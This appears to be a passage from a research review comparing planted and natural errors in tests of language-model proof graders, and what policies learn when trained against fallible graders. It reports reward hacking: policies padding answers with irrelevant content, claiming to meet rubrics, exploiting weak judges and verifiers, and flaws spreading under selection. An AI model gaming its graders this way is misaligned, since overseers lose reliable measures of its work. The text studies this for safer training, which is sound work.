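Yang and colleagues use a method between planting errors and waiting for a model to make them. They remove key steps from a correct reference proof and ask a model to fill them in. The model attempts correct steps, so its errors are natural, but the tester knows which steps to inspect. They say the resulting flaws are harder to notice than those in proofs that a model writes from scratch, and closer to the mistakes people make.

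The filled-in proofs still need human checking. Yang and colleagues had three models judge each proof, kept only unanimous verdicts as labels, and compared a sample from each batch with human judgments. The labels failed this comparison in 7 of 11 batches of filled-in proofs, but in only 5 of 19 other batches.

Most of the disagreements were false rejections. In the checked samples, people accepted about 30% of the filled-in proofs that the models had unanimously rejected, compared with about 15% in the other batches. This may be partly because some reference solutions are very terse, and a model could easily wrongly flag brevity as a gap.

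Natural errors could also supply matched pairs of flawed and correct proofs, as planted errors do. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models repair flawed proofs by following experts' corrections, to get more correct proofs for training a grader. They kept about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong models accepted. A tester could use each original as the flawed proof and its repaired version as the control. A human would also need to check the repairs, since graders are likely to accept proofs that strong models have already approved.

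### Errors that the experts miss too

Tests with natural errors have a weakness that planted errors avoid, which is that someone has to find the error first. Dekoninck and colleagues had two people judge about a tenth of their proofs, and the two agreed on 90.4%. If each judge is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 0.904, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx 0.05.$$

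GPT-5 matched the human labels 90.8% of the time. If 5% of the labels are wrong and GPT-5's mistakes are unrelated to the judges', its true accuracy is about 95%, which makes it about as accurate as a single judge.

The judges' mistakes and GPT-5's are probably related, though. Dekoninck and colleagues report that most disagreements arose because a judge had overlooked an error. A flaw that escapes an olympiad medallist may well escape GPT-5 too, and the dataset then wrongly labels the proof correct and counts GPT-5's acceptance as right. The most dangerous errors are the most likely to go unrecorded this way. The tester knows about a planted error however well it is hidden.

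Overall accuracy is also a poor substitute for the false acceptance rate. If 57% of the proofs were flawed, as in the whole corpus, an error rate of 9.2% could mean a false acceptance rate anywhere from zero to 16%.

### Which natural errors graders miss

Yang and colleagues sorted the 97 flawed proofs in their test set into types by hand, then measured how often an 8-billion-parameter grader rejected each type before and after training.

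| Type of flaw | Proofs | Rejected before training | Rejected after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified assumption | 15 | 53% | 62% |
| Incomplete logic | 55 | 43% | 57% |
| Invented result | 27 | 41% | 56% |

The trained grader still passed about 43% of the flawed proofs. These figures and its overall accuracy imply that it accepted about 90% of the correct proofs both before and after training, so the training did more than make it stricter. The grader that Mahdavi and colleagues trained did worse, rejecting far more correct solutions along with the wrong ones.

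The last two rows also give some evidence on whether omissions are harder to find than falsehoods. The grader rejected incomplete logic, which is mostly omission, as often as invented results, which are falsehoods. The categories are loose and one small grader doesn't settle the question, but this evidence comes from natural-language proofs, while that of Park and colleagues came from moral scenarios.

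Kong and colleagues tested larger models on harder material. They collected 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems and had experts with PhD-level training mark the errors. The experts separated fatal errors from those that a small correction would fix, because the first error in a proof is often not the one that invalidates it. A model then compared each grader's explanation with the experts' notes, and the last column of this table shows the results.

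| Grader | Correct proofs rejected | Flawed proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected for a sound reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 21% | 27% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22% | 29% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 62% | 35% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 5% | 61% | 31% |

These rates are for difficult cases. Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which Intern-S2-Preview-35B had given inconsistent verdicts and discarded the easy ones. The errors are therefore partly adversarial for this grader, which makes its row a poor measure of how it would do on ordinary proofs. Stronger models released since then may do better.

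The middle columns still matter for anyone choosing a grader. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly every correct proof, but it also passed more than half of the flawed ones. It would score very well on a test made up mostly of correct proofs. GPT-5.5 made the opposite tradeoff. It rejected 95 correct proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, such as when it treated a conventional omission as a real gap.

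Kong and colleagues also classified the errors in the flawed proofs that two of the graders accepted. Reasoning errors (unjustified leaps, circular arguments, false claims and miscalculations) and structural errors (incomplete arguments and wrong references to earlier steps) together accounted for 88% of the 112 proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted and 84% of the 251 that Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted. Kong and colleagues infer that graders have difficulty with flaws that require checking the whole argument.

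That inference also requires the number of flawed proofs of each type that the graders read, which the table of missed errors doesn't include. The percentages describe only the flawed proofs that the graders accepted, and reasoning errors would dominate those if they were the most common errors in the set.

A rough substitute comes from a separate test of proof writing, in which reasoning and structural errors accounted for 56% of the failures by Intern-S2-Preview-35B. If the 888 proofs had the same mix, GPT-5.5 would have accepted about 42% of the proofs with these errors and 7% of the rest. The true mix could be quite different, because several models wrote the proofs and Kong and colleagues filtered them. Still, only a very uneven mix would remove the gap entirely.

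This is fairly good news for planted-error tests, because the flaws that testers plant, such as dropped cases, false lemmas, changed signs and arguments from the converse, would nearly all count as reasoning or structural errors. Testers can hardly plant a strategy-level error, where the whole proof pursues the wrong goal or misreads the problem. Such errors caused 44% of GPT-5.5's failures at writing proofs, but they accounted for only 10% of the flawed proofs it accepted as a grader and 14% of those Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted.

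### Errors at the steps a model finds hard

Research on self-correction provides the sharpest contrast between planted and natural errors. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to solve four-digit multiplications and small sudokus step by step. They inserted one to four wrong steps at random places in a fifth of the training solutions, and followed each wrong step with an admission of the mistake and then the right step. They trained the models to produce the admission and the correction, but not the error.

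The test checked whether a trained model, given a partial solution that ended in an error, acknowledged the mistake in its next line. Some of the errors came from the program that had generated the training errors. Others came from a copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions, so they were mistakes the model itself was prone to make.

| Model and task | Inserted errors recognized | Natural errors recognized |
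|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Correcting the error was harder still. Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the inserted multiplication errors but only 40% of the natural ones. In a quarter of its failures on the natural errors, it repeated the wrong step.

For multiplication, the program that inserted errors could also produce most of the mistakes that models made naturally. Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 errors from the program for each of 100 natural mistakes per model, and for at least 95% of those mistakes, the draws included an exact copy. So the model still missed many natural errors even though it had trained on inserted ones with much the same wording. Wu and colleagues did not report this check for sudoku, where the largest drop occurred.

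This is probably because random insertion puts most errors at steps the model can do, so redoing the step exposes the mistake. A natural error occurs at a step the model gets wrong, so redoing it will probably give the same wrong result. A planted-error test of proof graders could have this problem too if most of the edits fall on routine steps.

But a model correcting itself has a different task from a grader. It has to notice an error in the middle of its own solution, immediately after making it, and the experiment tested whether training on inserted errors teaches this habit. A grader is prompted to look for flaws in a finished proof, usually written by another model, and doesn't have to repair them. The models in the study were also tiny, and the tasks were arithmetic and puzzles. The study is good evidence that learning to fix inserted errors may not carry over to natural ones, but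 only indirect evidence about how well a test with planted errors predicts grading performance.

The distinction between planted errors and errors models make unprompted is most relevant when the grader and the policy share a base model, because both may then find the same steps hard. Evidence from formal proofs is mixed. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, o3 accepted its own flawed proofs 33 percentage points more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, with a p-value of 0.066. Gemini accepted its own flawed proofs 10 percentage points less often than o3's, a difference that could easily be chance.

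### When planted errors are the harder ones

Planted errors don't always make a grader look better than it is. Ospanov and colleagues' untrained 9-billion-parameter grader had a kappa of 0.70 on the natural errors in Ma and colleagues' collection, but about 0.31 on the corrupted olympiad proofs, even with its usual reasoning phase.

Kappa makes the natural errors look easier to detect than they are, because the model-written proofs include many hopeless ones and many good ones, and a grader can score well just by telling them apart. The corrupted proofs all resemble a reference solution, which also affects how hard their errors are to detect. A single flaw in a polished proof can be harder to see than the several flaws in a typical failed attempt.

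Reference solutions and rubrics also affected the two kinds of error differently, making graders stricter on natural errors but more generous on planted ones. On natural errors, most of the improvement seems to have come from the rubric. When Ma and colleagues added a reference solution to the rubric, all six of their graders gave higher scores on average, and five became less accurate. A reference solution may encourage a grader to read the intended argument into a proof that lacks it, even when the proof was not copied from the reference.

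The SQL answers and the self-correction study suggest that planted errors are easier to detect than errors models make unprompted, while the corrupted olympiad proofs suggest that they can be harder. The difference depends on where the error is, how good the rest of the proof is, and whether the grader could have done the step itself. It would therefore be wrong to mark down every planted-error result by a fixed amount.

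### Does a good score on one set carry over to another?

The best argument for planted errors so far is that graders' results on them are consistent. Trojan-Bench has two sets of proofs, and models' scores on the two correlate at 0.89. If the ranking depended on the particular flaws the testers chose, the correlation ought to be lower.

The correlation between results on the hand-made and machine-made sets doesn't show that results carry over to natural errors, because both sets consist of planted errors that follow the same recipe. Some of the correlation must also come from general ability. Models ranging from weak to strong will rank similarly on almost any two mathematics tests, even if the tests involve different skills.

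Correlation also doesn't measure how far apart the two detection rates are. If every grader caught exactly 30 percentage points fewer natural errors than planted ones, the correlation between the two rates would be 1, and the planted-error test would always pick the best grader. But a grader that caught 90% of planted errors would catch only 60% of natural ones, so a developer who took the 90% at face value would expect it to miss 10% of natural errors when it would actually miss 40%.

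A proper comparison would test the same grader, with the same prompt and pass mark, on planted errors and natural errors in proofs of similar problems. Each set would include sound proofs as controls. Existing collections supply expert-graded natural errors. For an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 80% from one of 65%, the comparison would need about 135 flawed proofs of each kind. This would be much less work than building any of the datasets above. Matching the proofs by quality would also help, because otherwise the comparison would mostly show that bad proofs are easier to reject.

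### What software testing found

Software engineers have faced the same question about mutation testing for decades. They plant bugs by making small automatic changes to a program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and call each altered version a mutant. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) gives two reasons to expect that tests which catch mutants will also catch real faults. The first is that competent programmers write programs that are close to correct, so real faults are often small. The second, now known as the coupling hypothesis, is that tests sensitive enough to catch all simple faults will also catch most complex ones.

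In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) compared mutants, which are copies of a program with small planted errors, with 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five open-source programs. For 73% of the faults, the tests that exposed the fault also caught mutants that the other tests had missed. Test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even when the suites covered the same amount of code.

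The standard tools produced no matching mutant for about 10% of the faults, but could have done so with stronger or additional kinds of edit, such as deleting a statement or swapping two arguments. The remaining 17% had no counterpart. Many of these were faults in the algorithm itself or faults that developers had fixed by removing code. A small edit to a correct program can't replace its algorithm with a wrong one or restore a block of code that was removed.

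The nearest equivalent in a proof is the strategy-level error. If 44% is a typical share for strong models on hard problems, natural errors with no planted counterpart may be more common in proofs than in software. The assumption of competence is also weaker for proofs, at least on hard problems, where many model-written attempts are far from correct.

A more basic reason to doubt that coupling holds for graders is that a language model reads a proof without running it. When a test runs a program, a wrong value in the middle usually spreads to the output, whatever caused it. In the audit of CoT-Pass@k, graders accepted solutions with a changed number in the middle just as often as the originals, because nothing forced them to carry the wrong number forward. A grader may catch simple errors by recognizing familiar mistakes, and that skill may not extend to complex errors.

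The software evidence is also incomplete, because a collection of fixed faults leaves out those that nobody noticed. And a flaw in a policy's proofs can become more common when the grader rewards it, whereas missing a bug in testing doesn't make it spread through the program.

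## What policies do when trained against fallible graders

The grader's own scores can't show whether a flaw is spreading during training, so researchers also need an independent check of the same run. For olympiad proofs, that check is usually an expert, who is too slow to keep up with the many thousands of proofs in a run. The runs that matter most for proof grading are therefore the least thoroughly checked. Runs with better checks involve word problems, program code or access rules.

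### A small model trained to write proofs

Qu and colleagues released QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model, in April 2026. They first trained it to imitate proofs from the much larger DeepSeekMath-V2, then trained it with GRPO on olympiad problems. During GRPO training, GPT-OSS-20B graded the model's proofs using a rubric from Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro graded the proofs in the final evaluation.

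Qu and colleagues chose the training grader with two tests, neither of which used planted errors. The first had 438 solutions to 22 competition problems, with reference grades from humans. The second had solutions to 60 problems from the training set, with reference grades from Gemini 3 Pro. In both, they subtracted the average score for a problem from each solution's score, did the same with the reference grades, and averaged the absolute differences between the results. A grader that gives every proof two points too many therefore has zero error, which is sensible because a constant excess doesn't affect GRPO training either.

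On the human-graded solutions, GPT-OSS-20B did best with a prompt that required strict adherence to the rubric, with an error of 1.21 points. On the training problems, its error was 1.19, compared with 1.16 for the 120-billion-parameter version, so Qu and colleagues chose the smaller, faster model. Adding a reference solution made its grading slightly worse, as it had for most of the graders that Ma and colleagues tested.

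An average like this is a poor measure of rare, large mistakes. Suppose a grader marks 15 of 16 proofs perfectly and gives the last one a 7 instead of a 1. Its error is only 0.70, lower than that of any grader in these tests, yet a policy could learn to repeat whatever earned that 7. Like kappa, the measure also doesn't distinguish marks that are too high from marks that are too low.

Training made the model better at mathematics. Between the imitation stage and the finished model, the grades Gemini gave its proofs rose from 33% to 45% on ProofBench, the collection from Ma and colleagues, though they barely changed on a second set of proof problems. The most reassuring result was on problems with a known final answer, where accuracy rose from 57.5% to 67.5% even though the training set had no answer-only questions. Flaws that fool a proof grader would not raise that score. But a model can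 improve and still learn some flaws that its grader misses.

An experienced member of the team checked for reward hacking by grading a sample of QED-Nano's proofs and comparing the grades with Gemini's. The reviewer found no clear evidence of it, though Gemini was sometimes a little generous. The one large disagreement was over a geometry problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where Gemini gave the proof 7 points and the reviewer gave it 0. QED-Nano had written that proof inside a scaffold, a program that has the model write, check and revise many attempts. The proof is a long calculation in coordinates that uses $D$ first for a point, then for the number $\gamma^2 + \Delta^2$, and later for a number whose square is $\gamma^2 + \Delta^2$. Another expression is wrong, and the proof skips some of the hardest algebra as "straightforward (though lengthy)". Qu and colleagues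 don't regard this as deliberate, since other models often try similar calculations on the same problem.

The reviewer's notes cover 14 problems, each with one proof from the model alone and one from the scaffold. The reviewer gave 15 of these 28 proofs at most 2 points, and Gemini gave one of those 15 full marks. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 1% to 30%, so Gemini could still be passing a quarter of bad proofs. For another long geometry proof, the reviewer trusted Gemini's verdict instead of checking the algebra, so their agreement there isn't independent evidence that Gemini was right.

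One of the other flaws closely resembles a planted error. The proof applies Jensen's inequality, which requires a convex function, to the inverse hyperbolic tangent on the interval from −1 to 1. To show convexity, it computes the first derivative, $1/(1-x^2)$, which is always positive there, and presents it as the second derivative. The real second derivative, $2x/(1-x^2)^2$, is negative for negative $x$. The reviewer gave the proof 0, called the move "quite sneaky", and was surprised that "the verifier" had missed it. The reviewer probably meant the model's own checking step inside the scaffold, because Qu and colleagues count only one large disagreement with Gemini.

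The review examined the evaluation grader, Gemini, but QED-Nano was trained to score well with GPT-OSS-20B. If GPT-OSS-20B rewards a flaw that Gemini catches, the only sign would be a lower evaluation score. Flaws that both graders miss would go undetected, which could well happen because Gemini wrote the training rubrics and supplied half of the evidence for choosing GPT-OSS-20B. The reviewer also compared QED-Nano with its original base model and with a rival, but not with the version from just before reinforcement learning. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether any flaw became more common because the grader rewarded it. For example, QED-Nano's tendency to use heavy calculation, which makes mistakes harder to find, could have come from reinforcement learning or from the training before it.

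### A grader that changes with the policy

In DeepSeekMath-V2, published in November 2025, Shao and colleagues instead retrain the grader as the policy improves. They started with 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Experts scored a random sample of these proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. Shao and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the grader, which they call the verifier, to list the problems in a proof and predict its score. For a correctly formatted report, the reward is $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ is the verifier's.

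This reward has a loophole. The verifier can earn full marks on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing a flaw to justify it. So experts also scored a set of the verifier's reports, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned from them to judge whether the problems in a report exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward became a product:

$$R_{\text{verifier}} = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

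With this reward, a correct score earns little or nothing if the reason given for it is invented. A planted-error test makes the same distinction when graders must identify the flaw as well as give a verdict. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. But the meta-verifier produced both the reward and the 0.96 rating, so the improvement could be partly reward hacking.

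The verifier's score then became the reward for the policy. The policy also had to assess its own proof, and its reward, apart from a format check, was

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}}$$

where $R_{\text{self}}$ is high if the policy's score for its own proof matches the verifier's and the meta-verifier approves of the assessment. If the verifier gives a flawed proof 0, a policy that admits the flaw can earn 0.24 and one that claims perfection earns nothing. That rewards honesty, but only while the verifier is right. If the verifier wrongly gives the flawed proof a 1, the honest policy earns 0.76 and the one that claims perfection can earn the full 1.

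Shao and colleagues retrained the verifier on the improving policy's proofs, and eventually automated the labelling as follows:

1. The verifier reads a new proof many times.
2. Whenever a reading reports a problem, the meta-verifier assesses that report several times, and the report counts only if most of the assessments confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed reports agree on the lowest score that any reading gave, the proof gets that score.
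4. If no report of a problem survives, the proof gets a 1. In the remaining cases, the proof goes to an expert or is thrown away.

In the last two rounds, this procedure completely replaced the experts, and spot checks showed good agreement with them. Like any method based on repeated readings, it helps only with flaws that the verifier sometimes catches. A proof whose flaws the verifier never catches gets a label of 1, and the next verifier is then trained to accept it.

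At the end, experts graded the system's best proofs. They found complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and awarded 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam. These proofs came from a search that kept the attempts with the highest verification scores and stopped when one passed 64 separate checks. Such a search would also tend to find proofs that fool the verifier, so the experts' agreement is encouraging. At least on about two dozen contest problems, the search did not easily find flawed proofs that the final verifier would accept.

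The results don't show how much exploitation the retraining prevented. Measuring that would require a second run with the verifier left unchanged, and expert grades at intervals during both runs. Some of the paper's other comparisons don't measure it either, because the final verifier graded the proofs. For example, DeepSeekMath-V2 outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems that its developers chose, but its own verifier assigned the scores, so any proof that successfully exploited the verifier would have raised DeepSeekMath-V2's score.

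### Word problems with a known answer

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on grade-school word problems, with a language model judge as the only source of reward. The judge received the problem and the solution but not the right answer, and the reward came from how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked if the answer was correct. Wang used an answer key to measure the policies' real accuracy, but not to train them.

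The table shows results for the smaller policy, which has half a billion parameters. Wang set each judge's pass mark so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training.

| Judge | Accuracy on new problems, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33% → 9% | 45% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33% → 25% | 27% → 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% → 30% | 28% → 76% |
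| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 33% | 16% → 47% |

The last column is the most direct evidence here that a false acceptance rate measured before training can badly understate the rate during training. The rate tripled even for the best judge. The ranking was more stable than the rates, since the judge with the lowest rate at the start also had the lowest at the end.

Training the larger policy against the best judge raised the judge's false acceptance rate from 22% to 54% and left the policy's accuracy at 61%. When Wang repeated that training with the answer key as the reward, accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so using the judge had prevented a real improvement. The smaller policy did not measurably improve with the answer key either, so the best judge was not the reason its accuracy stayed flat. The weakest judge, however, surely caused the smaller policy's accuracy to fall to 9%.

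The accepted mistakes were ordinary. In one solution, three people have drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the policy gets every step right until the last, where it adds these up to 31 instead of 41. A tester could plant this same error, and a judge that missed it would be a poor choice for training.

These judges had to answer without first working through the problem, and a grader that reasons first should have no trouble with 5 + 8 + 28. Some of the rise may also be unrelated to the judge's weaknesses. Wang found that early training mostly makes a policy stick to its most probable answers. That probably leaves fewer garbled solutions among the wrong ones, so the remaining mistakes would be harder to spot even if the policy had learned nothing about the judge.

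### Criteria that a grader wrongly credits

Proof graders usually work from a rubric, which allows finer measurement because each criterion gets its own verdict. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. They used a panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, as the ground truth.

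Their measure, the exploitation rate, looks only at what the policy has just learned to get credit for. Every 25 training steps, they graded the policy's answers to the same test questions. For each criterion with weight $w$, let $N$ be 1 if the training grader credits it now but did not at the previous check, and 0 otherwise. Let $J$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it, and 0 otherwise. Then

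$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N J}{\sum w\,N}.$$

If the grader newly credits criteria worth 10 points and the whole panel rejects 4 points' worth of them, the rate is 40%.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In medicine with the weak grader, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave almost the same result as the original 7-billion-parameter policy, starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points.

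The rate could rise because real improvements run out, so that wrong credits make up a larger share of new credits. But the scores suggest exploitation too. With the weak grader, the training reward kept climbing after the panel's score had levelled off, whereas with the strong grader the two rose together. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak grader lost a quarter of its improvement after step 200, while the policy trained with the strong grader kept improving.

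A test before training ranked the two graders correctly but understated the gap between them. On the untrained policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about twice as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B in medicine and almost four times as many in science. Over the training runs, it wrongly credited about seven times as many.

The panel can be wrong, since its members match human experts only about as well as experts match one another. If all three share a weakness with the training grader, the exploitation rate won't reflect it. The rate is also a cautious estimate because it counts only unanimous rejections. Each combination of grader and subject had just one training run, so the percentages could easily differ in a repeat.

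GPT-5.4 sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some. In 35%, the grader credited something that the answer only implied, or accepted a claim without the reason that the criterion required. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a vague match with the topic. A tester can plant close counterparts of the first two errors in proofs by omitting a case from a case analysis or leaving a gap that the grader might fill in for the author.

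The proportions of each kind of error hardly changed during training and differed little between the two graders. The policies got credit for more flawed proofs as training went on, but the errors were of the same kinds, which helps anyone testing a grader in advance. The categories are broad, though, so they could hide changes within them.

A good grader can also apply a bad rubric correctly. After a policy was trained with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions, the panel preferred the policy's answers to the untrained model's 86% of the time when judging by the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answers 78% of the time. Training made the answers more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Rubrics for proofs usually contain deductions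 for errors, as QED-Nano's did, but a planted-error test that bases its target grades on the same rubric won't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

Graders sometimes reward flaws that aren't mathematical. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on science questions until 75% of its answers contained phrases such as claims to meet the rubric. When they told the same judge to give such claims no credit, the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) saw policies submit a lone opening brace as a complete answer, a habit introduced by earlier fine-tuning. Corrupting the mathematics of a sound proof can't produce flaws like these.

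### Which weaknesses policies exploit

Comparing two graders can't reveal which of their many differences matters. Arunkumar and colleagues isolated the differences by starting with a perfect grader and weakening it in seven ways, one at a time. The task was to explain why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data. Because there are only 124,416 possible requests, a program can compute exactly which features determine each decision.

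The true reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Precision is the share of the cited features that matter, and recall is the share of the necessary features that the explanation cites. If three features determine a decision and an explanation cites those three plus five irrelevant ones, its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so its reward is 0.55 before penalties.

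Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each weakened grader for 150 steps, and also scored everything it wrote with the perfect grader. Before this training, the model's true score on unseen rules was 0.731. Where the table shows two scores, they come from two runs.

| What the grader rewarded | True score after training |
|---|---|
| The exact reward | 0.838, 0.905 |
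| Citing enough features to fix the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall alone | 0.692 |
| The right decision, whatever the reasons | 0.714 |
| The exact reward, misreading each feature with 15% probability | 0.678, 0.648 |
| The exact reward, with similar features lumped together | 0.844, 0.806 |
| The exact reward for rules with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| The exact reward, with a language model reading the citations | 0.865 |

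The policy exploited only the graders in the second and third rows. Neither penalizes irrelevant features, so the policy learned to cite more and more of them. In one second-row run, the grader's average score ended at 0.940 when the true score was 0.667.

Random misreading did about as much damage, but the policy did not pad its explanations, and the grader's scores ended up below the true ones. A developer watching that run would see that something was wrong, whereas the exploited graders gave excellent scores. The grader that looked only at the decision failed because almost every attempt had the right decision. The scores were therefore tied, and the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

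The language model in the last row scored about 0.15 too high at the start, and Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected the policy to exploit it. The grader did no measurable harm in its single run, apparently because it still ranked explanations in nearly the right order. High scores alone are harmless in this kind of training, because a policy benefits from a grader's mistake only if the mistake ranks worse work above better work.

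These results suggest that a planted-error test could mislead if all its errors were omissions. A proof grader that checks only whether all the necessary steps are present would get a perfect score on such a test, because it would detect every deleted case and every missing justification. A policy training against that grader could then fill its proofs with irrelevant or false statements without being penalized, just as this one filled its explanations with irrelevant features. The test would need insertions as well as deletions to expose the problem.

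Arunkumar and colleagues ran a test of this kind before training, using explanations with known missing or superfluous citations. The grader in the second row preferred the worse of two explanations 21% of the time and tended to score too high. Those two results pointed to the padding that followed, but were much less informative about how severe it would be. In ten later runs with other models and software, the drop in true score ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment. With one model, the drop was close to zero until the researchers gave it more preliminary training, so a policy may need some competence before it can exploit a grader.

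### Errors that training rewarded but did not spread

The weaknesses in that experiment were artificial. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied naturally occurring ones in a popular set of programming tasks, where a solution counts as correct if it passes about three short tests. Some wrong programs pass, and they pass every time. Zhang fixed the hypotheses, the main analysis and the criterion for harm before running the experiment, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards.

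Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 tasks, one with the original tests as the reward and the other with a stricter set of about 105 tests per task. Each version had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang also used the stricter tests to score both versions on new tasks, treating the results as the truth.

Policies trained with the original tests earned 8.4 percentage points more reward, but did only 0.2 points worse on new tasks. The upper limit on that difference was 0.75 points, half the threshold for harm that Zhang had set in advance. False positives, programs that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones, barely grew as a share of rewarded programs, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Their share did not grow in 800-step runs with two other models.

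Even the stricter tests were imperfect. Zhang classified all 2,821 false positives by rules that a person had approved, and only 48% were definitely wrong programs, with an interval of 36% to 61%. Many of the others had failed because a strict test was mistaken, used an invalid input or assumed a different convention. The share classified as definitely wrong had been 69% under the first version of the rules, and fell as Zhang found more legitimate reasons for programs to fail the strict tests.

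The wrong programs mostly reflected mistakes that the models made anyway. On the tasks with the most persistent false positives, the models produced the same wrong outputs before training. Training also tended to reward wrong programs on the tasks where a sample of the untrained model's programs had revealed weak tests, with a rank correlation of 0.80. These errors count as natural errors that the tests failed to correct, rather than policy-found errors, because training did not make them more common.

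One reason is that a wrong program that passes earns the same reward as a right one, so GRPO reinforces both equally when they appear in the same group. A policy would drift towards wrong programs only if they were easier to produce, or if they were the only ones in the group to pass. The second case occurred in about 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, and that share did not grow.

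Grader errors could do more harm when models are trained to write proofs. If a model can write a correct ten-line program on some attempts, those programs compete with the wrong ones for reinforcement. But if the policy can't yet solve an olympiad problem, every proof in the group is flawed, and if the grader passes one of them, that proof gets all the reinforcement. The study also used small models and short runs, so it is better evidence that a grader that passes some wrong answers can be harmless than that it usually will be.

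## Predicting from a test before training what training will exploit

When every proof in a group is flawed, training can only reinforce some flaws over others. A simple model of this selection shows how a grader can do well on a planted-error test and still fail within a few rounds of training.

### Selection among flawed proofs

Suppose that a policy cannot solve a problem and that each of its proofs contains exactly one flaw. It makes flaw $k$ with probability $p(k)$, and the grader accepts proofs with that flaw with probability $a(k)$. The developer keeps the accepted proofs, discards the rest, and trains the policy until it reproduces the mix of proofs it has been given. The new share of flaw $k$ is then

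$$p_1(k) = \frac{p(k)\,a(k)}{\sum_j p(j)\,a(j)}.$$

The denominator is the grader's false acceptance rate on the policy's own proofs. After $n$ rounds with the same grader, the share of flaw $k$ is proportional to $p(k)\,a(k)^n$. The propensity $p(k)$ is counted once, but the acceptance rate $a(k)$ is multiplied in every round, so a rare flaw that the grader usually accepts can overtake a common one that it usually catches.

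| Flaw | Acceptance rate | Share at the start | Share after one round | Share after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign error | 2% | 58% | 27% | 3% |
| Missing case | 5% | 40% | 46% | 12% |
| Plausible false lemma | 60% | 2% | 28% | 85% |
| **False acceptance rate on all the policy's proofs** | | **4.4%** | **19%** | **52%** |

If a tester plants equal numbers of sign errors and missing cases, this grader misses 3.5% of them. That is close to the 4.4% of the policy's proofs that the grader passes before training. After two rounds of training, it passes more than half of the policy's proofs. The grader hasn't changed, so repeating the planted-error test would still give 3.5%.

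The size of the jump depends on how unevenly the grader performs. Write $\bar a_0$ for the false acceptance rate before a round and $\bar a_1$ for the rate after it. From the formula above,

$$\bar a_1 - \bar a_0 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(a)}{\bar a_0},$$

where the variance is over the policy's proofs. In the example it is 0.0065, so the first round adds 0.0065/0.0436, or 15 percentage points. A grader that accepted 4.4% of every kind of flaw would have zero variance, and its rate would stay at 4.4% indefinitely. An average detection rate can't distinguish these two graders.

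A flaw spreads only while the grader accepts proofs containing it more often than it accepts the policy's average proof. The grader accepts 5% of proofs with missing cases throughout. In the first round this is above the average acceptance rate of 4.4%, so missing cases become more common. In the second round the average is 19%, so they become rarer.

### When the policy can also write correct proofs

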